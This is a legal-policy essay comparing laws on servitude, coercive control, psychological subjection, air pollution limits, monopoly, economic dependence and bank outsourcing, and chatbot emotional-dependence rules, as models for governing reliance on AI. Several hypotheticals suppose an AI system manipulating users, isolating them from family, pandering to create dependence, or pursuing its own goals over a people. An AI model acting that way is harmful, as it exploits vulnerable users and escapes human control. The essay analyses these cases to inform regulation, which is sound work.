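A law that fined people for being unable to manage without an AI system would resemble the California law in *Robinson*, and it would penalise the people who most needed help. But a state could punish a caseworker for signing benefit decisions she had not read, even if she could no longer assess the claims herself. *Robinson* also does not stop a state from punishing someone for making another person dependent, because that is an act.

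### Slavery, debt bondage and peonage

The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1865, is a condition rule, meaning that it prohibits a state of affairs. It says that neither slavery nor involuntary servitude "shall exist within the United States", except as punishment for a crime. Criminal punishment requires an offender, so Congress has enforced the amendment by making it a crime to hold someone in servitude.

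International law also defines slavery as a condition. Under the 1926 Slavery Convention, it is the "status or condition" of a person over whom someone exercises "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership". The United Nations' *Slavery Convention*, a note on the treaty's history, says that the 1956 Supplementary Convention and the 1998 Statute of the International Criminal Court repeat this definition in substance. In a paper published by the International Criminal Court (2007), the legal scholar Jean Allain observes that it remains the agreed definition, which frustrates people who campaign against exploitation more broadly. The treaty's drafters knew that a person's situation can get worse by stages. In the preamble, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Treaty Series No. 778*, they wrote of the need to stop forced labour from "developing into conditions analogous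 to slavery".

No country now lets one person legally own another, so prosecutors have to show that someone exercised an owner's powers in practice. In 2008 the High Court of Australia restored the slavery convictions of Wei Tang, a Melbourne brothel owner. Five Thai women had agreed to come to Australia for sex work. Most owed more than A$40,000 on arrival, and they had to serve hundreds of customers to pay it off while other people held their passports. The court held that the women's agreement did not rule out slavery, and that a jury could consider whether Tang could buy the women, restrict their movements and use their labour almost without limit. Witnesses can describe these powers without saying whether the women felt enslaved.

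Debt bondage is even easier to prove from records. The 1956 convention, which the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library reproduces, defines it as the condition that arises when a debtor pledges his own services, or those of someone under his control, as security for a debt, and either the reasonable value of the work does not go towards paying off the debt or the length and nature of the work are not limited and defined. Suppose a man borrows 1,000 without interest and does work worth 200 a month. If the lender credits the full value, the man is free in five months. If the lender credits only 20 and adds 30 for food, a court can establish from the accounts that the debt grows by 10 a month and stands at 1,120 after a year.

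The convention also requires governments to bring about the complete abolition of debt bondage "progressively and as soon as possible", whether or not it counts as slavery. A government could therefore fail in this duty even if it had prosecuted every creditor it knew about.

In the United States the corresponding offence is holding a person in, or returning a person to, "a condition of peonage". The Supreme Court has described peonage as a condition in which the threat of legal punishment forces someone to work off a debt to a master. Prosecutors must prove the condition as well as the defendant's behaviour. In 1905 the Court overturned the conviction of Samuel Clyatt, who had seized two men in Florida and taken them back to Georgia. He was charged with returning them to peonage, but prosecutors had not shown that they had been in peonage before.

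The ban on peonage applies even if the debtor agreed to the arrangement. Under an Alabama law, a worker who took an advance on his wages and left without repaying it was presumed to have intended fraud. Alonzo Bailey had taken $15 for a year's farm work and left after little more than a month. The Supreme Court struck down the law in 1911. The law article *Peonage* explains that a debt a worker took on voluntarily could still lead to involuntary servitude. Bailey's employer could sue him for the $15, but the state could not use the threat of jail to keep him at work.

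### Psychological coercion on a Michigan farm

Many people stay in a bad situation for reasons that are harder to prove in court than debt or legal threats, which leave evidence. *United States v. Kozminski* (1988), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned two men with intellectual disabilities who worked on a dairy farm seven days a week, often for 17 hours a day. The Kozminski family at first paid them $15 a week and later nothing. The family fed and housed them badly, abused them physically and verbally, discouraged contact with relatives, and brought them back when they left. One of the Kozminskis threatened to have one of the men put in an institution.

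Prosecutors also argued that the family had "brainwashed" the men. A prosecution expert testified that the family's treatment had converted the men to "complete dependency", though an appeal court later ruled that the jury should not have heard this evidence. The trial judge told the jurors to ask whether the family had used enough compulsion to make someone in the men's position believe there was "no reasonable means of escape". This is close to asking whether the men depended on the farm. The jury convicted the Kozminskis.

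The Supreme Court ordered a new trial. It held that, unless Congress changed the law, involuntary servitude meant forcing someone to work through physical restraint, physical injury or the legal process, or by threatening any of these. The government wanted to include any deliberate means that left a victim with no tolerable alternative or took away the victim's power of choice. The Court objected that this definition could make criminals of a parent who kept an adult child working in the family business by threatening to withdraw affection, or a religious leader whose followers worked without pay. Whether an act was a crime would depend entirely on the victim's state of mind, so ordinary people would have no fair notice of what the law forbade. Prosecutors and juries would also have to decide which kinds of pressure were immoral enough to punish.

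Justice Brennan proposed a narrower test, under which any coercion would count if it actually reduced someone to a condition like that of slaves before the Civil War. The majority found this too vague as well, because it was unclear both how bad conditions had to be and what kind of conditions counted. The majority left that judgement to Congress.

The victims' weakness still mattered. An adult of normal intelligence might dismiss a threat of institutionalisation that would keep a frightened and disabled man on a farm for years. The Court also discussed the *padrones*, men who brought Italian boys to American cities in the nineteenth century and made them beg or play music in the streets. The boys had no family, schooling or other support, so they had no real way to escape. A padrone might therefore need few explicit threats, but the Court still counted the boys' situation as physical coercion.

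Congress responded in the Victims of Trafficking and Violence Protection Act of 2000, which stated that servitude laws should reach nonviolent coercion. The Act created the offence of forced labour, which a person commits by knowingly obtaining another's labour or services through threats of serious harm, abuse of the legal process, or a scheme intended to make the worker believe that stopping work would bring serious harm. A 2008 amendment clarified that serious harm can be psychological, financial or reputational. The harm must be serious enough to make a reasonable person "of the same background and in the same circumstances" keep working to avoid it.

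This resembles the trial judge's instruction in *Kozminski*, which also compared the victims with other people in their position. But for this offence the jury must consider the defendant's threat or scheme and how severe the harm would have been, as well as the victim's belief. The terms are still open to argument. For example, a parent's threat to withdraw affection is a threat of psychological harm, and the offence excludes ordinary family quarrels only because the harm must be serious enough to compel a reasonable person.

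### Coercive control and psychological subjection

Forced labour laws do not cover someone who controls another person without wanting work from them. England and Wales, Scotland, and France have created offences that can cover this. The offences in England and Wales and in Scotland concern abuse in close relationships, while the French law was a response mainly to cults and self-styled gurus.

| | England and Wales, 2015 | Scotland, 2018 | France, 2024 |
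|---|---|---|---|
| Who can commit it | A partner, ex-partner or relative | A partner or ex-partner | Anyone |
| Conduct | Repeated or continuous controlling or coercive behaviour | Abusive behaviour on at least two occasions | Serious or repeated pressure, or techniques liable to alter judgement |
| Result | A serious effect on the victim | None, but physical or psychological harm must be likely | Subjection that seriously damages health or leads to a seriously harmful act or omission |
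| State of mind | Knew, or ought to have known, of the effect | Intended harm or was reckless about it | Intent |
| Longest sentence | 5 years | 14 years | 3 years, or more in aggravated cases |

The Domestic Abuse (Scotland) Act 2018 names dependence explicitly. Behaviour towards a partner can be abusive if its purpose or likely result is one of five "relevant effects":

- making the partner dependent on, or subordinate to, the abuser
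- isolating the partner from friends, relatives or other support
- controlling, regulating or monitoring the partner's daily activities
- depriving the partner of freedom of action, or restricting it
- frightening, humiliating, degrading or punishing the partner

For example, a man might keep his wife's bank card, make her ask for bus fare and stop her from taking a job. A Scottish prosecutor does not have to show that she became dependent. It is enough that he meant her to, or that a reasonable person would expect her to. The whole course of behaviour must also have been likely to harm her, and he must have intended the harm or been reckless about it. He has a defence if his behaviour was reasonable in the circumstances, as it might be if she had a gambling addiction and had asked him to look after her money.

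Under the Act, dependence therefore helps a court to recognise abusive behaviour but is not itself unlawful. The court does not have to measure how dependent the victim has become, so a woman with enough savings or determination to resist can still be a victim of the offence.

The offence of controlling or coercive behaviour in section 76 of England's Serious Crime Act 2015 applies only if the behaviour made the victim fear violence on at least two occasions, or caused them serious alarm or distress that substantially disrupted their everyday life. This test could be hard to meet if the victim has adapted so completely that nothing alarms them any more. The section does not define "controlling or coercive", but government guidance describes controlling behaviour as acts designed to make a person "subordinate and/or dependent", for instance by isolating them or depriving them of the means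 to escape. The original offence also excluded former partners who lived apart, even though control often continues after a separation. Parliament removed that restriction with effect from 2023.

Few cases have ended in conviction. Police in England and Wales recorded nearly 25,000 of these offences in the year to March 2020, when courts were convicting only a few hundred people a year. In the year to March 2021, Scottish prosecutors received about 1,600 charges under the 2018 Act, roughly 5% of all domestic abuse charges. The definitions are not necessarily at fault, because victims often withdraw from domestic abuse cases of every kind and police can document one assault more easily than months of small restrictions. But the figures do suggest that a pattern of control can be hard to prove in court even when the law defines it clearly.

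Since 2001, French law has punished people who exploit someone in a state of psychological subjection. Since May 2024, it has also been an offence to place or keep a person in that state. For the new offence, the prosecution must prove the pressure or techniques used, the state of subjection, and serious harm resulting from it. A guru's follower who stops taking his insulin may therefore be a victim, but not one who gives up his evenings and suffers no harm. The maximum sentence rises to five years if the victim is a minor or particularly vulnerable, or if the offender uses an online service.

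Only the French offence requires the court to find that the victim ended up in a state of subjection. Critics worried that such a vague concept could be used against unpopular religions, much as the U.S. Supreme Court had feared in *Kozminski*. The main safeguard is the requirement of serious harm, but it also means that prosecutors often can't act until the harm has occurred. French courts have had little time to decide what counts as subjection or as a technique liable to alter judgement.

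### Is ungoverned AI a form of servitude?

In *Artificial Intelligence Subordination* (2022), the American law professor Emile Loza de Siles argues that AI without adequate regulation threatens people with a digital form of involuntary servitude. She defines "AI subordination" as compelled labour in which people's data is used as an input by AI systems that assess them. The term does not refer to following another's instructions. Her main examples are people whom governments judge using AI bought from private companies.

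Her argument begins with what a person is. Courts have long extended the protection of a person beyond the body. In the 1780s, a Pennsylvania court treated a blow to a French diplomat's cane as an attack on the diplomat. Loza de Siles argues that the data surrounding people are now likewise part of them. Because companies claim property rights in these data and feed them to AI systems, she argues, people become inputs to production, as enslaved people were on plantations. In one of her examples, a sheriff's department in Florida gave a company data on people it had arrested, used the company's system to score their risk, and later said it no longer had access to the data.

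She then compares people's conditions under slavery and under AI. Enslaved people had almost no rights and could not go to court, and she argues that people whom AI misjudges also have little chance of redress. She describes the US Social Security Administration using AI to review judges' draft decisions on disability benefits, which she says left some people without benefits that a judge had been ready to grant. Part of her evidence for this is an unpublished student report. Loza de Siles also compares the passing of slavery from mother to child with systems that raise a child's risk score because a parent has had contact with the police. The higher score can contribute to the child losing their liberty.

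These practices can be serious injustices, but servitude laws require somebody to hold the victim. In the Florida case, the sheriff detained people and the company kept their data, but the data alone gave neither an owner's power over them. A hospital doesn't gain that power over patients by keeping their records. The cane case does not show otherwise, because it protected the cane as part of the diplomat, and someone who bought the cane would not have acquired any power over him.

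Some of her examples involve real coercion. A person under arrest can't refuse to be processed, and a disabled claimant may have no other income. But they are coerced into giving up information or accepting a decision, while American forced labour law requires the defendant to obtain labour or services. It is a stretch to call someone's arrest record their labour. Producing data by using social media is a little closer to work, since the company profits from what users do there, but usually nobody threatens them with serious harm if they stop.

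Clicking "accept" on a company's terms would not by itself defeat a claim of servitude, since Bailey agreed to his contract and Tang's workers agreed to come to Australia. Loza de Siles is right to distrust that kind of consent. But a lack of consent would not establish servitude either, because many other wrongs, such as theft, also happen without consent.

Loza de Siles presents her comparisons as a sample, not a full analysis. They support her call for clearer rights to challenge automated decisions better than they support a charge of holding someone in servitude. Most of the people she describes are open to domination by officials and companies, and few depend on AI to reach a goal of their own. AI could still be used in ordinary forced labour. If an employer used software to track migrant workers and threatened to have them deported for leaving, the employer would be the holder, the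 threat would be the coercion, and existing law would apply without any new theory of the person.

### A holder, a vulnerable person, a pattern of conduct and a resulting state

Most of these laws share a structure. They involve a holder, who can be put on trial, and a person whose position makes them vulnerable, for instance because of a debt, a disability or a shared home. The holder does certain things, usually over a period of time, and the person ends up, or is likely to end up, in a state such as servitude or dependence.

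The laws give different weight to these four parts. Scotland's Act requires behaviour on at least two occasions but no proof of the resulting state. France requires proof of the state and of serious harm, but one act of sufficiently serious pressure can be enough. Vulnerability is often not a formal element, but it helps a jury understand why a threat worked. None of the laws makes it a crime simply to be someone another person cannot manage without, as parents are to a newborn baby.

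Suppose the shop owner's AI provider refused to hand over her records and threatened to report old errors to the tax office if she left. This would be coercive, but forced labour law would not apply because the provider wants her money, not her work. Nor would the British laws, because she and the provider are not relatives or partners. A prosecutor would probably charge the provider with blackmail.

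The French offence could apply more widely, since anyone can commit it and French courts can convict companies. If a company deliberately used a chatbot to cut users off from their families and persuade them to stop medical treatment, prosecutors might be able to prove every element of the offence. Intent would be much harder to prove if the company had only trained the system to please its users, and rules written for AI companions may suit that case better. A new offence that used Scotland's recklessness standard or England's "ought to know" standard, and did not require a personal relationship, would make it easier to hold a company responsible for effects it had been warned about.

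No court could convict the AI system itself under these laws. If a system manipulated people in ways that nobody had intended or could have foreseen, a court could identify the victims and the condition they were in, but nobody guilty of holding them in it. These offences also protect human beings, so they don't fit the benefits office, which can't be frightened, isolated or enslaved. The office's claimants can be harmed, but they did not choose the system and may never know that it exists.

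Convicting a holder may also leave the person as dependent as before. The two men on the Kozminskis' farm could not simply start new lives by themselves. County officials helped them leave and found them places in an adult foster care home. Similarly, a user whose chatbot provider had been convicted might need friends, treatment or another way to do her work, which a prison sentence would not provide.

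## Laws against dependence that no single act creates

Some harms can't be blamed on any one person or company. Dirty air comes from thousands of chimneys and exhausts, most of them legal, and a country's banks can come to depend on one cloud company through hundreds of separate contracts that each made sense. Laws against such harms usually regulate the result and make someone responsible for fixing it, regardless of who caused it.

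### Limits on dirty air

EU law, most recently the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2881* (2024), sets maximum concentrations for several air pollutants and makes member states responsible for staying below them. Balkan Green Energy News' *European Union strengthens air quality standards* reports that for 2030 the annual limit for PM2.5, particles small enough to travel deep into the lungs, falls from 25 micrograms per cubic metre to 10, and the limit for nitrogen dioxide halves to 20. EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2022)542* (2024) also lists a daily PM2.5 limit of 25, which a place may exceed on no more than 18 days a year.

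A monitoring station can show that air pollution exceeds a legal limit without anyone finding out who caused it. Suppose the limit for PM2.5 in a town is 10 micrograms per cubic metre, and 4 micrograms blow in from elsewhere. Four factories each add 0.9, which is less than the 1 microgram their permits allow. Traffic and home heating add another 3, though every car and stove meets its own standard. The total is 4 + 3.6 + 3 = 10.6, so the air exceeds the limit although nobody in the town has broken a rule.

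The authorities now have to cut the total by 0.6 micrograms, to 10. They could lower each factory's permit to 0.75 or reduce everything the town itself emits by about 9%, and the directive lets them choose. If a fifth factory applied for a permit, the authorities could refuse it even if the owner truthfully said that one more factory would make little difference.

States can act before a limit is breached. An EU member state on course to miss a 2030 air quality limit must submit a "roadmap" by the end of 2028, according to BMLUK's *New EU Air Quality Directive*, a guide from Austria's environment ministry. From 2030, it must have a plan for every area that exceeds a limit. Short-term measures can include restricting traffic or suspending construction work. Similarly, under the section of the US Clean Air Act published by GovInfo, the federal environment agency sets national standards. OpenJurist's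 *42 USC 7410* gives each state up to three years to adopt a plan for meeting them.

In both systems, a condition rule binds the state, and the state writes conduct rules for factories and drivers. Courts can enforce the state's duty. In 2008 the EU's highest court held that a resident of Munich could demand an action plan from the authorities. In 2021 France's top administrative court ordered the government to pay €10 million for half a year's failure to clean up the air in several cities. The new directive also lets people claim compensation from national authorities for damage to their health if the authorities broke the rules intentionally or negligently, according to EUR-Lex's *Cleaner air for Europe*.

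The European Environment Agency estimates that deaths attributable to PM2.5 in the EU fell by about 45% between 2005 and 2022. Much of that fall came from ordinary conduct rules on engines and power stations, which might have been adopted without the limits. The limits gave citizens a way to show that those rules were not enough, but enforcement was slow. The French payment came more than a decade after the limit it concerned took effect. The limits are also partly a political compromise. The World Health Organization recommends no more than 5 micrograms of PM2.5, half of what the EU will allow in 2030, and the European Parliament's *Ambient air quality and cleaner air for Europe. Recast* gives 2050 as the date by which the air should no longer be harmful.

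### Monopoly without misconduct

A dominant company can leave its customers with no alternative, and American law does not forbid this in itself. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids monopolising. Since a 1966 Supreme Court decision, the government has had to show that a company has monopoly power and that it gained or kept that power deliberately, rather than through a better product, more business skill or good luck. Courts usually order the company to stop the conduct, and occasionally they break it up.

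Several reformers wanted to remove the need to prove misconduct. In 1968 a White House task force proposed a Concentrated Industries Act, which would have broken up large firms in major industries where four or fewer firms made at least 70% of sales. Senator Philip Hart's Industrial Reorganization Act of 1973 would have presumed monopoly power if four or fewer firms made half the sales in a market, if a firm's profits stayed above 15% of its net worth for five years, or if firms had not seriously competed on price for three years. *Sense and Nonsense About Monopoly*, a hostile article in Reason at the time, said the bill "would define bigness as badness". In 1976 Hart tried a narrower bill that would have abolished the defence of having a superior product. In 1978, according to Dougherty, Kirkwood and Hurwitz, the law professor John Flynn urged a national commission to consider letting the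 government challenge substantial and persistent monopoly power without proving misconduct. He expected this to make cases faster and remedies better.

Congress passed none of these proposals. Hart died in 1976, and President Johnson had received the task force's report after announcing that he would not run again. The economic case for the proposals was also weakening. The reformers believed that few firms in an industry led to high prices and weak competition. Hovenkamp (2009) writes that the task force's report helped provoke the younger academics who discredited this theory. These academics argued that a firm may be large because it is efficient, in which case breaking it up punishes success and raises costs. A 1979 critique on the Cato Institute's website treats no-fault monopoly as a solution whose supporters had not settled what the problem was.

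The government also had a poor record of breaking up dominant firms. William Kovacic's *Failed Expectations*, a history of these attempts, says that most students of the subject see "a chronicle of costly defeats and inconsequential victories". The government sued IBM in 1969 and dropped the case in 1982. A no-fault law would have shortened such trials, but someone would still have had to work out how to divide the company without ruining it.

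The idea still has supporters. *Submission from Robert Lande*, which the law professor sent to a congressional committee, argues that sanctions on all monopolies would increase innovation, prevent the waste of fighting to keep a monopoly, and reduce inequality. But these proposals would do little about reliance on a technology that many firms sell. Ten equally large AI suppliers would pass all of Hart's market-share tests, even if none of their customers could work without AI.

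The United Kingdom has had a no-fault law since 2002. Under the Enterprise Act, the competition authority can open a market investigation when it reasonably suspects that a feature of a market prevents, restricts or distorts competition. The feature can be the market's structure, the behaviour of sellers, or the behaviour of customers, such as rarely switching sellers. If the investigation confirms the harm, the authority must take whatever steps are reasonable and practicable to remedy it. It does not have to find that anyone broke the law, and it does not fine anyone for past conduct.

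In 2009 the authority's predecessor ordered the airport operator BAA to sell Gatwick, Stansted and one of its two largest Scottish airports. BAA owned them lawfully, because the government had privatised them together. After several court challenges, BAA sold Stansted in 2013. After a 2016 investigation of retail banking, the authority required the largest banks to let customers share their account data with other firms, which made it easier to compare and change banks. In July 2025 an investigation found that competition in cloud services was not working well, partly because customers found it hard to switch providers. It recommended that the authority look at Amazon and Microsoft under a newer law on powerful digital firms.

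This law answers the fairness objection better than Hart's bills did, because the authority examines each market before acting and can choose a remedy much milder than a break-up. The legal test is still harm to competition, so the authority could order AI providers to let customers take their records with them, but probably could not order a ministry to keep its caseworkers.

### Firms and workers with one important customer or supplier

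A supplier can have power over a particular customer without dominating a market. Germany, France and Italy have laws against abusing that kind of power.

| | When one firm depends on another | What the stronger firm may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | It has no sufficient and reasonable alternatives, and there is a clear imbalance of power | Unfairly hinder it, or treat it differently without good reason |
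| France | Case law asks mainly whether it has an equivalent alternative | Exploit its dependence abusively in a way that could affect competition |
| Italy | The other firm can impose an excessive imbalance of rights and duties, taking into account whether satisfactory alternatives exist | Abuse its dependence, for example by arbitrarily ending the relationship |

These definitions are close to Emerson's account of dependence. All three laws allow a firm to have dependent customers but restrict what it can do with that dependence, so in Pettit's terms they guard against domination. The stronger firm bears the duty, and the remedy can be an order to stop, damages, a fine or, in Italy, voiding the abusive agreement.

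Lawmakers have adapted these rules to digital markets. German law has recognised since 2021 that a firm can depend on another for access to data. Since 2022, Italian law has presumed that firms depend on a digital platform if it plays a decisive part in reaching customers or suppliers, unless the platform proves otherwise. France's best-known case concerned independent shops that specialised in Apple products. The competition authority found that Apple had abused the shops' dependence on it, for instance by leaving them short of new products that its own stores had. The authority fined Apple €1.1 billion in 2020 for this and other practices, and an appeal court later cut the fine to about €372 million.

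Such cases are uncommon, partly because a firm that complains risks losing the partner it cannot replace. The shop owner whose AI provider triples its price would also struggle to win if another company sells similar software on fair terms, because a German court would probably find that she has a sufficient alternative. She would still be unable to do her accounts herself after switching.

A 2007 law in Spain instead classes a self-employed person as "economically dependent" if at least 75% of their earnings from work come from one client and they meet other conditions, such as having no employees. The client then owes them some of an employee's protections, including 18 working days off a year and compensation if it ends the contract without good cause. A translator who earns €1,500 a month from a publisher and €500 from other clients is exactly at the threshold. If she earns another €100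 a month elsewhere, the publisher's share falls to 71% and she loses the protection, although she still can't afford to lose the publisher.

A client can also avoid the rule by giving a worker slightly less work, or by choosing workers who don't ask for the status. A decade after the law came in, only around ten thousand people held the status, far fewer than worked mainly for one client. The threshold's main advantage over testing whether a worker has alternatives is that it is easy to check, but it measures only how much of a person's income comes from one source. A popular translator who works mainly for one publisher could meet it even if she has a waiting list and could replace that publisher within a week.

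### Banks and the companies that run their computers

Financial law comes closest to regulating dependence on technology directly. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Before a firm signs a contract for an important function, it must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether it already buys too much from that supplier. It must also have, and test, a plan for leaving the supplier without disrupting its business or harming its clients. The contract must provide for a transition period during which the supplier keeps providing the service.

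DORA also covers suppliers that matter to the whole financial sector. European supervisors collect registers of firms' contracts and use them to decide which suppliers are critical. They consider how many institutions use a supplier, how serious its failure would be and how hard it would be to replace, for example because of "the lack of real alternatives, even partial". ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) announced the first list, which includes 19 companies according to Banco de España's *Supervision of critical ICT third-party providers*. A supervisor then checks how each company manages its risks.

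Individual exit plans are not enough, because plans that would each work alone can fail when carried out at the same time. Suppose ten banks of equal size use one cloud company, and each plans to move to the same competitor, which has room for only two of them. If the first company failed, eight banks would be unable to move. A supervisor who has seen all ten banks' registers and exit plans can notice this problem, which no single bank could see from its own plan.

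Before DORA applied, banks would have found it hard to end much of their outsourcing. *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (European Central Bank, 2025) reports that, at the end of 2023, 82% of the critical functions that large banks had outsourced to outside companies were difficult or impossible to move to another supplier. Of those, 95% were also difficult or impossible to take back in-house, so about 78% of the outsourced critical functions were hard or impossible to move either way. Half of the outsourcing budget went to 30 suppliers. These percentages combine difficult cases with impossible ones. An earlier ECB analysis (2024) put the share of such contracts that were *impossible* to take back in-house at 20%, and the share that were impossible to move to another supplier at 5%. The figures also cover outsourcing of all kinds, not just AI.

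It is too early to say whether DORA has reduced this dependence. Malta's financial regulator published its findings on local firms in October 2026. Legal 500's *MFSA Dear CEO Letter* (2026) reports that more firms were assessing whether they relied too heavily on one supplier, but some contracts lacked required terms and some arrangements had no formal contract. A firm can also comply without keeping any ability to do the work itself, because DORA lets it plan to move to another supplier instead of bringing the work back in-house.

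Separate EU guidelines are stricter on that point, at least in principle. Mondaq's *Beyond Outsourcing* explains that the European Banking Authority's September 2026 guidelines on services other than computing keep an earlier rule meant to prevent financial firms from becoming "empty shells". A bank that handed over everything, including the ability to supervise its suppliers, would break this rule however well those suppliers performed.

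The UK places new duties on the suppliers as well. In 2021, a Bank of England committee warned that reliance on a few cloud and other suppliers could threaten financial stability (HM Treasury, 2024). The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* (2000), as amended in 2023, lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if a failure or disruption at the supplier could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Act sets no numerical threshold, but the Treasury must consider how essential the services are and how many firms use them.

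The UK's first designations of critical third parties took effect on 13 July 2026. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* names companies from the Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle groups. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* cites a cloud failure in October 2025 that affected many financial firms at once. Regulators oversee only the services these companies provide to finance, and the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) stresses that banks remain responsible for their own contingency plans. None of the four groups was designated specifically for its AI models. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee welcomed the designations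 but said the government might later need to add specific AI firms.

The British Treasury designates companies whose loss could threaten financial stability. Regulators can order a designated company to do, or stop doing, almost anything that serves the regulators' objectives. If the company breaks the rules, they can also forbid banks from using it, but only if the ban will not threaten financial stability. A sudden total ban would therefore rarely be lawful for the companies that banks most depend on, though a regulator could restrict some services or allow a long transition.

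### Whole peoples

International law outright condemns one form of collective subjection, foreign domination. In Resolution 1514 of 1960, the UN General Assembly declared that "the subjection of peoples to alien subjugation, domination and exploitation" denies fundamental human rights. It called on states to take immediate steps to transfer all powers to the peoples of territories that did not yet govern themselves. A related resolution, adopted the next day, helped to identify those territories by two criteria, geographical separation from the country that ran them and ethnic or cultural distinctness from it.

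No state voted against Resolution 1514, though nine abstained, including Britain, France and the United States. The resolution was not binding in itself, and colonial rule ended mainly because of independence movements and political pressure. But in 2019 the International Court of Justice relied on it as evidence of binding custom when it advised that Britain had to end its administration of the Chagos Archipelago as rapidly as possible.

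The resolution condemned the condition of colonial rule, so governing kindly was no defence. It also stated that a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparedness should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence. On that principle, people who had forgotten how to run their own affairs would still have the right to take them back. But an immediate transfer would work badly for the benefits office, which would have no staff ready to take over.

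Applying the resolution to AI would stretch its meaning, because "alien" meant foreign and the duty to leave fell on a state. If a foreign government threatened to withdraw AI services to dictate another country's laws, lawyers could argue that it was violating the right of that country's people to choose their own political path, although the rules against intervening in another state's affairs would fit better. A foreign company could make the same threat for its own reasons, but it has no territory to hand over, and any legal duty to restrain it would fall mainly on states.

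An AI system with its own goals would be even further from what the drafters had in mind. Someone could argue that rule by a system belonging to no people is alien to all of them, but international law has no way to order a machine to withdraw. A more promising argument would place the duty on the people's own government. Two human rights treaties of 1966 require states to promote self-determination, and a state could hardly do that while giving away its citizens' ability to change course. But a people might freely choose to delegate, and self-determination would protect that choice too, unless the choice left their children unable to choose differently.

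### What carries over to AI

A government could be responsible for a country's overall dependence on AI, as it is for air quality, even if every purchase of an AI system was lawful. Nobody would need to show which office or company had made the dependence excessive. Air quality law's requirement to submit a roadmap before a limit is broken would be even more useful for AI. A town's air can clear within days when traffic stops, but a benefits office needs a year to train new caseworkers, so a duty that began only at the point of failure would come too late.

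The test of whether alternatives exist can also be applied to dependence on AI, as long as it covers alternatives to AI as well as to a particular supplier. Competition law, the rules on economic dependence and DORA all generally accept a second supplier as a sufficient alternative. The rule against "empty shells" is more relevant to dependence on AI itself, but it applies to one firm at a time. Bans on abuse would still help where a supplier exploited its position, and market investigations could reduce the cost of switching.

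Nothing yet measures dependence on AI the way a monitoring station measures air pollution. Ten micrograms of PM2.5 per cubic metre means the same in Warsaw and Lisbon, but the same share of work done by AI can go with very different degrees of dependence. Spain shows that a legislature can still choose a simple number, though the resulting law protects some people who don't need it and misses others who do. Unlike dirty air, AI can also be useful to the people exposed to it. Reducing its use could slow benefit payments or worsen medical care, so a legal limit would have to protect the ability to manage without AI while leaving people free to use it.

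Air quality law also works only if the authorities remain able to act. Officials can still draw up a plan to clean the air while it is polluted. But if officials under a similar law on AI dependence relied on AI to measure dependence, write the plan and inspect the results, they would need to break their own dependence first. The courts meant to hold them to the law might have the same problem.

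## Laws on emotional dependence on chatbots

Since 15 July 2026, Chinese law has forbidden companies to pander to chatbot users so heavily that the users become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer. Two months later, the European Commission proposed a rule against designs likely to make children dependent. New York and California already had laws on AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship or romance, but these mostly require reminders and plans for helping users in a crisis. An Australian proposal of October 2026 targets chatbots that seek emotional intimacy with users.

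These laws differ in what triggers them, and therefore in what somebody has to prove.

| Law | What it targets | Who has to show what |
|---|---|---|
| China, in force since July 2026 | Acts that induce dependence, the company's aims, and signs of dependence in a user | A regulator shows the act and its effects, or that the company found signs and did nothing |
| EU KIDS Act, proposed September 2026 | Design features with a likely effect | A regulator shows that dependence is likely; the company must have tested for risks first |
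| New York, in force since November 2025 | Acts, such as leaving out a reminder | The attorney general shows the breach |
| California, in force since January 2026 | Acts, such as leaving out a reminder | An injured person shows the breach and the injury it caused |
| EU AI Act, bans in force since February 2025 | Manipulation, or exploiting a vulnerability | A regulator shows distorted behaviour and significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |
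| South Korea, in force since 2020 | The user's actual state | Nobody is accused; the government has to respond |

### China's duty to watch for dependence

The Chinese rules cover services that imitate a person's character and way of talking to provide continuing emotional interaction. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's Japanese translation of the full text, lists customer service, work assistants and teaching tools as exempt unless they involve such interaction.

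Article 8's ban on inducing dependence seems to have three parts: excessive pandering, resulting dependence or addiction, and damage to the user's real relationships. A man who talks to a virtual girlfriend for four hours every night but sees his friends as often as before may be dependent, but the company has not broken this ban if a regulator has to show all three parts. Article 10 avoids this problem by forbidding companies to make dependence, or the replacement of social contact, a goal of the service. An internal plan to keep lonely users online for longer could be enough to prove such a goal, regardless of the effect on users.

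The rules also require companies to watch for excessive dependence and to be able to warn users about it. When companies notice signs of dependence, they must prominently remind the user, for example with a pop-up, that an AI system is producing the conversation. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists a second reminder, about time spent, as another duty towards users who show such signs. In the translated text, however, that reminder goes to all users after every two hours of continuous use. This makes it much easier to enforce than a reminder based on signs of dependence, because a timer can trigger it and an inspector can check it.

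The rules do not define "excessive dependence" or its signs. A company's duty to act begins when it notices these signs, so it benefits from noticing fewer of them, though having no means of detection would break Article 10. Services with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users must send the authorities a safety assessment. The assessment must cover how long people use the service, their ages and how the company handles emergencies, but the required topics do not include how many users are dependent.

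China's rules require a company to intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user shows clear signs of suicide or self-harm. The December 2025 draft was stricter in one respect. It required a human moderator to step in, according to Sofi (2026) in *What China's Emotional AI Rules Get Right About Chatbot Design*, whereas the final text leaves open what form the help takes. Sofi warns that contacting people about remarks that were never serious can itself cause harm. Suppose that in one week 1,000 of a service's million users are in real danger, and its software flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 people correctly and 9,990 wrongly, so about eleven in twelve calls to relatives would be mistaken, and some of those would go to the relative the user was complaining about.

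Companies may not offer minors virtual partners or virtual relatives, and a regulator does not have to show that a minor was dependent on one to enforce this ban. Companies need a parent's consent to offer under-14s any other service of this kind. They must also provide a mode for minors with time limits, and tools that let parents see an overview of their children's use and block particular characters.

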